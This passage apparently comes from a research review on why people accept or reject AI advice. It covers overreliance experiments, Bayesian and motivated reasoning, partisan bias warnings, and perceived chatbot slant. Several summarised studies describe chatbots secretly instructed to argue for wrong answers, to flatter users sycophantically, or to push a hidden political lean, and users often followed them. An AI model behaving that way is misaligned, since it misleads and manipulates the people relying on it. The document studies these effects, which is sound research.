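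Users' resistance can cancel out the benefit of a good system. The review cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which a chatbot outperformed physicians on a test of diagnostic reasoning, yet physicians with access to it did no better than those without. It also mentions two systems used in hospitals. Clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients fared no differently.

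Most of this evidence predates current chatbots. The review's search ended in May 2025. Of its 45 studies, 29 used images or video and only 3 used large language models, which means few of the clinicians could question the AI about its advice.

### Wrong advice that people accept

The judges and clinicians were willing to overrule a machine, though they often chose the wrong occasions. In two recent sets of experiments, people given wrong advice mostly followed it.

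*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent an answer. In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6 per cent. In a repeat that used stored wrong answers from the same model, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

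The next experiments added payments for some participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. In the third numbered study, a reminder of these terms accompanied every question. The results below are percentages of all questions, and wrong answers make up the remainder.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
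| **No AI, no money at stake** | 32 | 28 | 40 |
| **AI available, no money at stake** | 2 | 11 | 87 |
| **No AI, money at stake** | 41 | 27 | 32 |
| **AI available, money at stake** | 8 | 16 | 76 |

People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. Those with access to the AI consulted it on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 when no money was at stake, and they declined to answer more often and got more answers right. But they still declined far less often than people without AI. Under the payment rule, the average participant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and people declined to answer only 1 per cent of questions without money at stake and 7 per cent with it.

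Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation is that participants may have applied a sound threshold but overestimated the AI's reliability. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants with both AI access and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, about twice as high as those with only money at stake. Under the payment rule, anyone who thinks an answer has a better than even chance of being right should give it. Participants had no obvious way to discover that they were overestimating the AI, since nobody told them which answers were right.

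With no money at stake, people answered more questions when AI was available but got fewer right. Trusting the AI must therefore have led some of them to answer wrongly where they would otherwise have been correct, not just where they would have admitted ignorance, although a few of those correct answers would have been lucky guesses. The experiments do not show how people treat a chatbot that is usually right. When the researchers tried the questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, the models often answered all but the hardest one correctly.

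People can also fail to reject an assistant after talking to it at length. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an advisor. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5 (since retired), secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Participants were all warned that the advisor might not always be correct.

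The 128 participants in the second experiment received no feedback on their answers. In the final conversation, the assistant persuaded 90 per cent of those for whom it had been right all along and 89 per cent of those for whom it had been wrong all along. Some participants had noticed a difference but didn't act on it. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often the assistant was incorrect, participants gave the reliable assistant an average of 3.0 and the unreliable one 4.0.

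### When objections track error

The two other experiments with GPT-4.5 show the effect of feedback. In the first, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The third randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. In its final conversation, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so agreeing with it meant giving up a correct belief. The table gives the percentage of participants who agreed with the assistant by the end of the final conversation.

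| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsure of their answer, feedback** | 95 | 61 |
| **Unsure of their answer, no feedback** | 90 | 89 |
| **Confident and correct, feedback** | 67 | 21 |
| **Confident and correct, no feedback** | 38 | 48 |

Feedback taught people to resist an assistant that had been wrong every time, but 61 per cent of those who were unsure of their answer still gave in to it after just seeing it fail four times in a row. The researchers estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance, because these participants had so little confidence in their first answer. Without feedback, the difference between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance.

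Feedback also made people more likely to accept a reliable assistant's first mistake. Among participants who were confident and correct, 67 per cent of those who had seen the assistant proved right four times gave up their answer, compared with 38 per cent of those who had received no feedback. Participants had learned from feedback how far to trust the assistant in general, but this did not help them recognise its one wrong answer. Users of a chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time would have much the same problem.

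A fourth experiment tested GPT-5 and human advisors, none of which was always wrong. All participants received feedback. GPT-5 prevailed in 90 per cent of final conversations when it had been right throughout and in 55 per cent when it had been right half the time. For human advisors the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see software as more predictable than humans, or that the human advisors didn't know enough to argue well even when they were right.

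People need to know something about a question to spot a particular error. In an exploratory analysis combining all four experiments, the researchers estimated how often a language model would persuade people, depending on their initial confidence. At 50 per cent confidence, the model would persuade 82 per cent of those whose first answer was right and 83 per cent of those whose first answer was wrong. At 90 per cent confidence, it would still persuade 60 per cent of those who had been right, compared with 77 per cent of those who had been wrong. Confident people resisted false arguments better when they had good reason to be confident.

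Arguments give such people something to test, at least when they can see the reasoning. In the third experiment, some participants received only a one-line hint giving the assistant's answer. Without feedback, when the hint contradicted them in the first four rounds, they accepted 25 per cent of true hints and 32 per cent of false ones. Participants who had a conversation accepted 81 per cent of true claims and 48 per cent of false ones. Conversation helped people tell true claims from false ones, but it also led them to accept more false claims than hints did.

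Some wrong answers are hard to defend without an obvious contradiction. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, but in some conversations the model had to argue for day 5. It abandoned that position 54 per cent of the time, whereas it never conceded on 11 of the 30 questions. Across the experiments, a language model that conceded persuaded 8 per cent of the people who had disagreed with it, compared with 71 per cent when it held firm. These results are limited evidence that users find contradictions themselves, because the model sometimes conceded in its first message.

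Outside the laboratory, a chatbot's answers can also contradict each other. Futurism reported that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, first said that Charlie Kirk was fine, then accepted that he was dead, and later claimed again that he was alive. A user who saw all three answers would have known that at least one was wrong, even without following the news. A user who saw only the last answer would not have had that clue, and neither would any user of a chatbot that gave the same wrong answer every time.

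Quick feedback is rarer still. A user who asks for directions soon finds out whether they were right, but someone who follows advice on diet or investments may wait years, and even then the result will have many causes. The woman who takes vitamin C gets a kind of feedback every winter, but it misleads her. Hospitals can often check a diagnosis later, but none of the 45 medical studies tested whether giving clinicians feedback on their performance would help them decide when to overrule the AI.

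## Telling motivated rejection from reasonable doubt

A researcher can score a user's rejection of an AI output with only the correct answer, but explaining the rejection also requires knowing what the user believed beforehand and what he hoped to hear. The explanation matters to designers because a user who doubts an answer on reasonable grounds should respond to better evidence, while a user who rejects it because he wanted a different answer may respond less.

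Kunda (1990) distinguished two kinds of goal. People who want to be accurate choose the beliefs and methods they consider most appropriate to the problem, whereas people who want a particular conclusion choose those they think most likely to lead to it. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, point out that someone can have both goals at once. Their example is a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is bad for him. He may resist the claim because he enjoys coffee, or because being a coffee drinker is part of his identity. But he may also have read several studies that found no harm, and his reply to a chatbot could sound the same in all three cases.

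### What a rational user would do

The vitamin C calculation assumed that the user knew how accurate the chatbot was. Real users have to judge the answer and the AI at the same time. Suppose a user gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the AI is reliable, meaning right nine times out of ten, and a 30 per cent chance that it does no better than a coin flip. The AI then asserts the claim.

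| | Chance beforehand | Chance the AI would assert the claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim true, AI reliable** | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.063 |
| **Claim true, AI guessing** | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| **Claim false, AI reliable** | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.063 |
| **Claim false, AI guessing** | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.135 |

The products add up to 0.276. The claim is true in the first two rows, so her belief in it should rise to 0.078 ÷ 0.276, or about 28 per cent. The AI is reliable in the first and third rows, so her belief in its reliability should fall to 0.126 ÷ 0.276, or about 46 per cent.

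The user still thinks the AI's claim is probably false, and she now trusts the AI less than she did. She would sound stubborn if she typed this into the chat, but she has followed Bayes' rule exactly.

She would be wrong to leave the claim at 10 per cent unless she had been certain from the start that the AI was guessing. If she lowered her trust to 46 per cent and then used that figure to discount the same answer, she would count her surprise twice and wrongly put the claim at 19 per cent.

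Even a user who stays at 10 per cent may not be reasoning from a wish. People often give new evidence too little weight when they have no stake in the result, as the radiologists did with AI predictions. To show that a wish is affecting people's judgment, a researcher has to find that they treat welcome and unwelcome answers differently when they find both equally plausible.

### Judging a source by what it claims

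Economists have long known that rational people will think better of sources that agree with them. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) modelled news readers who cannot tell directly how good a newspaper is. These readers infer that it is better when its reports match their expectations, so a newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy has an incentive to slant its reports towards what they expect. This incentive weakens when readers can later find out what happened. A company whose users rate its chatbot's accuracy without checking the answers has a similar incentive.

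Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?*, used simulations to examine what happens when otherwise ideal reasoners misjudge the quality of their evidence. They compared judging sources by outcomes with judging them by how well their claims fit expectations. The objection to the second method is that it can entrench error, since someone who starts out wrong will trust the sources that could correct her less.

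Suppose the user in the worked example is wrong about five unrelated matters, and on each of them gives the truth a 10 per cent chance. A reliable AI tells her the truth about all five. Her belief that it is reliable falls from 70 per cent to 46, then to 23, 10, 4 and finally 1 per cent. Her confidence in the first claim, which had risen to 28 per cent, falls back to under 11, because she now thinks the AI was probably guessing. Her confidence in the other four ends up at the same level. She has followed Bayes' rule throughout, but she now distrusts a reliable source and her views on the five matters have barely changed.

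A single check would have prevented much of this. If she had looked up the first claim, her belief in the AI's reliability would have risen to 81 per cent on finding it true or fallen to 32 per cent on finding it false. Designers therefore still have a problem to solve when users rationally reject correct answers, and making answers easier to check is a more promising response than trying to change users' motives.

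### Why many experiments cannot separate the causes

Much of the evidence for motivated reasoning comes from politics, where people's beliefs and preferences tend to go together. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises two standard designs. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but vary its conclusion. In the other, they keep the information the same but vary which party endorses it. If people rate the unwelcome version as less convincing, researchers often conclude that people's preferences distorted their reasoning.

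But each change affects more than people's wishes. Suppose a researcher shows opponents of gun control a chatbot's summary of a study. Half read that stricter laws reduced murders, and half read that the laws made no difference. The first group may dislike its summary, but it will also find the summary less plausible, and the worked example shows that implausible claims should lower trust in their source. Changing the endorsement has a similar problem, because readers may have found one party's claims more accurate in the past.

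The same difficulty arises in a well-known medical experiment. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Ditto and Lopez (1992) gave students a sham saliva test for an enzyme deficiency. Students who received an unwelcome result took longer to decide that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it. They also rated the test as less accurate and listed more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

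These results are evidence that people examine unwelcome information more closely. But a student who feels well has some reason to expect a healthy result, and a careful doctor might also retest after a surprising one. A similar study of AI answers could record how often users open the sources behind welcome and unwelcome claims. This would show designers which claims users try to check, but prior beliefs could still explain the difference.

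Experiments that measure how far people revise their beliefs after good and bad news have also had mixed results. Of eight that Thaler cites, three found that people respond more to good news and five did not. People usually respond too little to news of either kind, which can hide a modest effect of what they want to believe.

### Removing prior belief from the comparison

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) avoids the problem by fitting each message to its recipient. In one question, participants were told that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and had to estimate the rate in 2016. They gave the number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low, which is the median of their beliefs. The correct answer was 53.

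Each participant then saw a message that the answer was greater or less than their own guess. The message was chosen at random to come from either "True News", whose messages were always true, or "Fake News", whose messages were always false. Participants did not know which source it came from, and rated the chance that it was True News on a scale from 0 to 10.

Someone whose median is 50 believes there is an even chance that the true rate is higher than that. True News sends "greater" if the rate is higher, and Fake News sends "greater" if it is lower, so she should consider both equally likely to send that message. The same is true of "less". Neither message gives her any information about its source, so her estimate of the chance that the source is True News should not change.

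People who cling to their prior beliefs, or who respond weakly to evidence, should also rate the two messages equally. Thaler writes the belief of a motivated reasoner as

log odds of True News afterwards = log odds beforehand + log(strength of the evidence) + φ × (appeal of the message if true − appeal if false)

The two sources are equally likely to send the message, so the strength of the evidence is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Only the last term can make someone trust the two messages differently. The number φ measures how susceptible a person is to motivated reasoning and is 0 for someone who follows Bayes' rule.

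Thaler ran the main experiment in June 2018 with Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Of the 987 who passed attention and comprehension checks, 627 preferred the Democratic Party and 270 the Republican Party. Thaler excluded the other 90, who rated the parties equally, from most analyses. More accurate guesses and ratings gave participants a better chance of a $10 bonus.

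Nine topics were political:

- violent crime under Obama
- how many children from poor families move up the income scale
- racial discrimination in hiring
- girls' and boys' grades in mathematics
- refugees and violent crime in Germany
- scientists' views on the cause of climate change
- gun laws and homicide in Australia
- the party loyalties of journalists
- how well each party's supporters did in the experiment

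Participants also estimated how their scores compared with other people's, and answered neutral questions such as the latitude of the centre of the United States.

On the political topics, participants rated messages that suited their party 9.1 percentage points (standard error 0.6) more likely to come from True News than messages that did not. The gap was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics when each was tested separately. Compared with messages on neutral topics, participants trusted messages that suited their party about 4 points more and messages that did not about 5 points less. The estimates imply a gap of about 4 points for someone who rates the two parties equally and 14 for someone who rates one at 100 and the other at 0.

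Participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on these topics, which follows if motivated reasoning had already affected their guesses. Someone who guesses too low because she wants the number to be low will get the message "less" from Fake News and welcome it.

### How much a wish distorts belief

The average rating was about 57 per cent, so the 9.1-point gap means roughly 62 per cent for welcome messages and 53 per cent for unwelcome ones. A wish shifted the odds in either direction about as much as advice from a source that is right 55 per cent of the time. In the worked example, the user initially estimated that the AI was right 78 per cent of the time. If she also had an average wish for the claim to be false, her belief in it would rise to about 25 per cent instead of 28. If her wish were as strong as that of the most partisan participants, it would rise to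 about 23 per cent.

A user who stays at 10 per cent is therefore resisting much more than a typical political wish would explain. Either her wish is unusually strong, or she gives the AI's answers little weight whatever they are. This comparison is rough, since it applies an average from one experiment to a different setting, and a smoker may care more about a health answer than a voter does about a murder rate. But it fits Thaler's view that evidence limits how far people can distort their beliefs, which implies that precise information should bring motivated reasoners' beliefs closer together.

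Other explanations for the gap fit the evidence less well. Participants revised their guesses in their party's favour after seeing the messages, which they would have had no reason to do if they were giving flattering answers they didn't believe. Misunderstanding what a median is also seems a weaker explanation, because the gap was much the same among guesses exactly halfway between a participant's own upper and lower bounds, where confusing the median with the mean should matter less.

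Participants may have imagined Fake News as biased against their party instead of simply wrong, and this alternative is the hardest to exclude. If they did, an unwelcome message would be good reason to suspect Fake News. These participants should also have learned more from welcome messages than from unwelcome ones they trusted equally. Thaler found no clear sign of this, though the data were too imprecise to rule out that some participants thought this way.

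A replication in July 2019, with 982 people who preferred one of the parties, found a smaller effect. The gap was 7.1 points on questions with the original wording and 3.5 points on other political questions, some of them new. The effect was no longer significant for the question on crime under Obama, the one on mathematics grades or the one on journalists. Politically motivated reasoning probably exists, but its strength on any one topic is uncertain.

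### Departures from Bayes' rule without a wish

Thaler's method is especially important because Bayes' rule describes people poorly even on subjects where they have no preference. Participants in a study by Kovach and colleagues judged from faces whether strangers were over 21. They had little reason to care about the answer, yet they changed their beliefs more when the AI contradicted a strong belief than when they had been unsure.

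Bayes' rule predicts roughly the opposite. With the AI in the worked example, someone who starts at 50 per cent should rise by 28 points, someone at 10 per cent by 18, and someone at 2 per cent by only 5. A researcher who used these figures as a standard might call the unsure participants stubborn and the confident ones gullible, even though they all followed the same habit.

The data fitted a different rule better, in which a person finds the belief closest to her own that agrees with the recommendation and moves part of the way there. If the AI says "more likely over 21", someone at 10 per cent moves part of the way towards 50, and someone already at 70 does not move. A person who started at 10 per cent and moved slightly less than halfway would arrive at 28 per cent, the same figure Bayes' rule gave for the user in the worked example, so one revised belief is not enough to tell which rule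 someone is using.

Kovach and colleagues gave about half the participants details of the AI's training, its overall accuracy and how often it made each recommendation for people over and under 21. The same pattern appeared with and without this information, so a designer who publishes a chatbot's accuracy should not expect users to apply Bayes' rule to it.

People depart from the rule in this way even when they have no wish for a particular conclusion, so some researchers think that motivated reasoning is blamed too much. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, argued that people fall for partisan fake news mainly because they do not think enough. Others think that careful thinking makes people better at defending what their political group believes. More able people should be less biased on the first view and more biased on the second.

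*Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) reports that people with higher cognitive ability were better at telling true news from false, even when the correct answer went against their own position. But on some topics, higher ability went with more motivated decisions. The results suggest that complex topics produce more motivated reasoning than simple ones, perhaps because they leave more room for argument. Overconfident people responded less to new information, and people with more trust in institutions showed weaker motivated reasoning, though trust may not be the cause. A designer therefore cannot assume that an expert audience will respond well to unwelcome answers, particularly on complex topics.

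### A proposed test for AI answers

The following protocol adapts Thaler's design to chatbots. It is a proposal, not an established test.

1. Choose questions with numerical answers that researchers can verify. Include some that participants care about and some that they don't. For example, if 1,000 adults catch 1,000 colds over a winter without vitamin C, how many would 1,000 similar adults catch if they took it every day?
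2. In an earlier session, ask participants whether they hope each number is high or low. Hutmacher and colleagues note that many people differ from their political group on particular issues, so party membership is a poor substitute for asking.
3. Ask each participant for a median. Then ask whether they would rather bet that the answer is higher or lower, and let them adjust the number until they have no preference.
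4. Explain that one of two assistants will reply. One is always right and the other is always wrong, and a coin flip decides which of them the participant gets.
5. Show a single sentence in fixed wording, such as "The number is higher than 700". Leave out reasons and sources, because they would give participants other evidence about the assistant.
6. Ask for the chance that the message came from the accurate assistant, and then for a new estimate of the number.

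The score is the average trust in welcome messages minus the average trust in unwelcome ones. It should be about zero for a rational participant and for one who is merely slow to change her mind. The neutral questions would reveal habits such as a general preference for the answer "higher". They would also show whether a gap comes from trusting good news too much or bad news too little.

More realistic assistants would make the test less sensitive. The researcher could use the AI from the worked example, which has a 70 per cent chance of being reliable and otherwise guesses. Since each participant considers "higher" and "lower" equally likely, trust should stay at 70 per cent after either message. But a wish as strong as the average one in Thaler's experiment would produce a gap of only about 3 points, because even a reliable assistant is sometimes wrong and one that guesses is often right.

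A researcher using the always-right and always-wrong assistants would need roughly 200 people answering nine questions each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 3.5 points, if answers varied about as much as in Thaler's experiment. The test could not diagnose one user, because a score based on nine answers would have a standard error of around 18 points, twice the average gap that Thaler found. A company could use the test to compare topics or groups of users, but should not use it to label a particular customer's objection as motivated.

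Perceived slant is a more serious threat here than it was for Thaler, because many participants will arrive with opinions about real chatbots. Suppose they disregard the instructions and assume that the bad assistant gives unwelcome answers 80 per cent of the time, whatever the truth. A rational participant should then give a welcome message a 71 per cent chance of coming from the good assistant and an unwelcome one only 38 per cent, a gap of 33 points without any motivated reasoning. Researchers could look for this suspicion by comparing how far participants revise their estimates after welcome and unwelcome messages that they trust equally. They could also run the test with unnamed assistants and again with assistants given a well-known chatbot's name, to see whether the name changes the gap.

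## When users reject the source instead of the claim

The user in the worked example trusted the AI less because its answer surprised her. Other people distrust an AI before it answers, often because of what politicians or journalists have told them about it. If they think it favours the other side, better evidence may not help much.

American politics encourages people to reject AI as a source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the political scientists DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) describe how both parties now question whether chatbots are neutral. President Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Prominent Democrats have warned that AI reproduces the biases in what people write, and left-wing organisers have started a "QuitGPT" movement. DiGiuseppe and Robison studied whether such attacks make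 a chatbot less able to correct false beliefs. Earlier work by Goel and colleagues (2025) had only measured whether people thought AI was neutral, so its results could have been due to other differences between people who trust AI and people who don't.

### A warning before the conversation

In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans took part in the experiment. They chose between pairs of statements about the economy, one a common misconception and the other the consensus among orthodox academic economists. The six misconceptions were:

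- The federal government should balance its budget as a household does.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Every job that an immigrant takes is one less for a citizen.
- Trade deficits close factories and send jobs abroad.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

Each respondent then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) about one misconception they held. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence. Before the conversation, they randomly assigned each respondent to see one of four screens. The last column of the table shows how much less the conversation persuaded each group than the control group, on a five-point scale of agreement with the misconception.

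| Group | What the screen showed | Loss of persuasion (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Nothing, only a waiting screen | – |
| **General notice** | AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced | 0.03 (0.09) |
| **Lighter warning** | ChatGPT's training data lean towards the party the respondent opposes | 0.27 (0.09) |
| **Stronger warning** | The same, with details of Sam Altman's political ties and a photograph | 0.34 (0.09) |

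Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that he had donated to Democrats and saw him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump. This information was true, but it had little detectable effect beyond that of the lighter warning.

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points in the control group and by 0.86 points after the stronger warning, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40). The share of people who completely gave up the misconception was 34.4 per cent in the control group and 22.1 per cent after the stronger warning. People who saw this warning also rated ChatGPT as less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Their general trust in chatbots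 also fell, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation.

The 28 per cent figure may understate how much the warning reduced persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who had expressed at least moderate agreement with a misconception, and such people tend to give milder answers the second time regardless. Every participant had a conversation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fall in agreement came from this tendency. If it accounted for 0.2 points in every group, the warning would have removed 34 per cent of the real persuasion. The chatbot would still have kept about two-thirds of its influence over people who had just read that it was biased against them.

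One of the six statements, that the government should balance its budget, also fits the label "misconception" poorly because it is partly a question of values. A person could understand the economics and still agree with it. Users who resisted ChatGPT on the other five were mistaken by the standard of mainstream economics.

### Whether the discount was reasonable

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, people who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they were more dismissive. The researchers had expected that a warning might lead people to ignore the chatbot and give short, dismissive replies. To measure argumentativeness, they had another language model, GPT-5 mini, compare pairs of transcripts and pick the one with the more argumentative respondent. They measured dismissiveness the same way. They consider the results closest to motivated reasoning,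 in which a partisan attack moves people to defend their side.

A careful person who has read that a source may be biased should question it more closely. Finding a chatbot unconvincing might also lead people to argue with it more, since they have more to argue about. The transcripts show that warned users still engaged with the claims, so a designer would be wrong to assume that someone who calls a chatbot biased has stopped listening.

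The size of the effect is no evidence of motivated reasoning either. Suppose a respondent gives the economists' view a 20 per cent chance and expects an unbiased ChatGPT to be right nine times in ten. Before the warning, she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that ChatGPT would contradict her whatever the truth. If the warning raises that to 20 per cent, Bayes' rule implies that ChatGPT's answer will shift her belief about 27 per cent less. Her suspicion would be partly correct, because the researchers had told the model which side to take, but that side was the economists' view, and they had not told it to favour either party.

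A better test is whether people consider the direction of the alleged bias. A Republican who supports rent control, which is more popular on the left, might read that ChatGPT leans left and then see it argue against rent control. A left-leaning source has no obvious reason to invent that argument, so the warning should, if anything, make it more credible. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison report that the warnings still reduced persuasion after accounting for whether the misconception matched the respondent's party. People seem to have discounted the source as a whole without working out which of its claims the bias would affect.

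That could be motivated, or it could be a crude rule for dealing with people from the other side. Some respondents may not have known which party each idea belonged to. If respondents were defending their party, Thaler's results on political news suggest that the warning should have affected committed partisans most. But its effect was not detectably larger for strong partisans or for people who deeply distrusted the other party, although comparisons between subgroups are imprecise. The experiment shows that an accusation of bias makes people harder to correct, but not how much of their resistance came from wanting to be right.

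Democrats and Republicans talked to the same model, and each group was warned that it leaned towards the other party. It cannot have leaned towards both overall, so at least one group was misinformed. Neither group could check the warning, so even a reasonable response to it led many people to keep a false belief.

### Disagreement as a sign of bias

Users may see a chatbot as biased simply because it disagrees with them, even without a politician telling them it is. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots about political topics such as gun control and abortion. They instructed some chatbots to validate the participant's views and others to challenge them. Participants saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that challenged them as highly biased.

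The users were right that the disagreeable chatbots were biased, since those had been instructed to oppose them. But they wrongly thought the agreeable chatbots were neutral, when those gave a one-sided selection of facts. Any complaints of bias from these users would have been accurate, but a lack of complaints would not have shown that a chatbot was neutral. This is a problem for a company that tracks such complaints, because it will hear about slant mainly from users who dislike it.

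Calling the chatbot biased did not protect participants from its influence. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports figures from the preprint showing that, compared with a control group, talking to the disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 percentage points less extreme, while talking to the agreeable one made them 2.68 points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. These changes are small and followed brief conversations, but they show that people can reject a source and still absorb some of what it tells them.

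In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. When chatbots provided facts, those that agreed with participants affected the extremity of their attitudes differently from those that disagreed. Without facts, agreement and disagreement had the same effect on extremity. Validation instead affected how much participants enjoyed the conversation. So a chatbot that challenges users politely but offers no evidence would probably lose some of their goodwill without changing their minds. The researchers also found that people preferred agreeable chatbots when they had a choice, so in ordinary use many would never stay with a disagreeing chatbot long enough to hear its facts.

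A 2026 Michigan study of 482 adults found a purer case of rejecting the source. When an AI disagreed with people's choices, their opinion of the AI changed, but their confidence in the choice stayed about the same. The rational user of the previous section would have revised both, because the disagreement is evidence about the question as well as about the AI.

People do not always reject an AI that contradicts them. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to read short descriptions of symptoms, pick one of three diagnoses and rate their confidence. A recorded AI voice then agreed or disagreed with them, and they chose again. They changed their diagnosis 45.7 per cent of the time when the voice contradicted them and 1.2 per cent when it agreed. They also took longer to decide after a contradiction.

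Participants' confidence rose when the AI agreed with them and hardly changed when it contradicted them. This pattern resembles the Michigan result, but nearly half of the contradicted participants had switched to the AI's diagnosis and were now rating their confidence in that. An unchanged average can therefore include both people who switched and felt sure of the new answer and people who kept their original diagnosis. Researchers who measure confidence after a disagreement should report the two groups separately.

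The patients in that experiment were invented, and participants had little reason to prefer one diagnosis to another. They probably found the AI's contradictions implausible at worst. The researchers had not marked any option as correct, so the experiment can't show whether switching was wise. The results do make it unlikely that disagreement alone turns most people against an AI.

People sometimes take bad news better from an AI than from a person. In the first four studies of *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and were more willing to accept it, when an AI rather than a human had made it. This advantage presumably depends on people believing that the AI has nothing against them, and a partisan warning attacks that belief.

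### When users are right about the slant

Some users who complain of slant are describing the answers accurately. The evidence that DiGiuseppe and Robison cite for a left-wing lean includes a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. Across 180,126 assessments, respondents perceived nearly all the models as leaning left, and one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics.

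Many Democrats also saw this lean, and they had less reason to be annoyed by the answers, so it is less likely that the perception only reflected Republicans' dislike of them. But this is still a measure of perception. Both groups could share a mistaken idea of what a neutral answer would look like, and respondents compared the answers with each other, not with an agreed standard of neutrality.

Most of the topics were questions of values, which facts alone cannot settle, so Westwood and colleagues doubt that their respondents were mistaking plain facts for politics. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how users react to the economic misconceptions in the warning experiment. There, a user who senses a slant may only be reacting to an unfamiliar fact.

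When the researchers prompted the models to take a neutral stance, the answers became more ambivalent and respondents saw them as more neutral. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. This seems a clear improvement for questions such as whether the government should spend more on defence. But on whether tax cuts pay for themselves, an ambivalent answer would be less informative, even though it would please more people. A designer who wants answers to appear neutral first has to decide which questions have a correct answer, and this decision matters more if the company also uses slant ratings as a training target.

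A second line of research examines what models write rather than relying on users' opinions. *IssueBench* (2025) contains 2,490,576 prompts asking for help writing essays, articles and other texts about an issue. It combines 3,916 templates based on real users' requests with 212 issues from real chatbot conversations, each framed in three ways. These prompts are closer to ordinary use than the questionnaires researchers often give models, because few people ask chatbots to complete political surveys. On a subset of 20 issues, all the models tested aligned much more closely with Democratic than with Republican voters in the United States.

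The two methods have different weaknesses but reached the same result, so a Republican had good reason to suspect that these models leaned left. He had much less reason to reject a particular answer about trade deficits. Both studies are from 2025, and companies have since replaced many of their models, partly under political pressure to change how they answer, so the lean of current chatbots needs to be measured again.

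### Slant that users miss

Users also fail to notice real bias. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an early model, without telling them that it had been instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants used it to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They also played the role of a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare.

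In the budget task, people in both parties moved towards the chatbot's position. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave 5.0 more to education. Opinions shifted in a similar but less uniform way. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one had already moved people of both parties in a liberal direction without being told to take a side.

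On the unfamiliar topics, about 81 per cent of opening questions asked what the topic was, so most participants were not looking for a political argument. Someone who thinks she is looking up a definition has little reason to ask who wrote it, and she has no prior belief that a slanted answer would contradict.

Afterwards, 54 per cent of those who had used a biased chatbot said that it was probably or definitely biased. To judge how well they could detect bias, we would have to compare this figure with the share of people who said the same about the neutral version. For the same reason, a rejection rate alone does not measure sensitivity.

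Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the chatbot influenced participants who noticed its bias and those who did not, though they caution that their sample may have been too small. The result is a little surprising because people whom a chatbot has won over are less likely to call it biased, which might create a difference even if noticing the bias gave no protection. The researchers also saw hints that people who claimed to know more about AI were less affected, mainly among Democrats, and treat this as an idea for further research.

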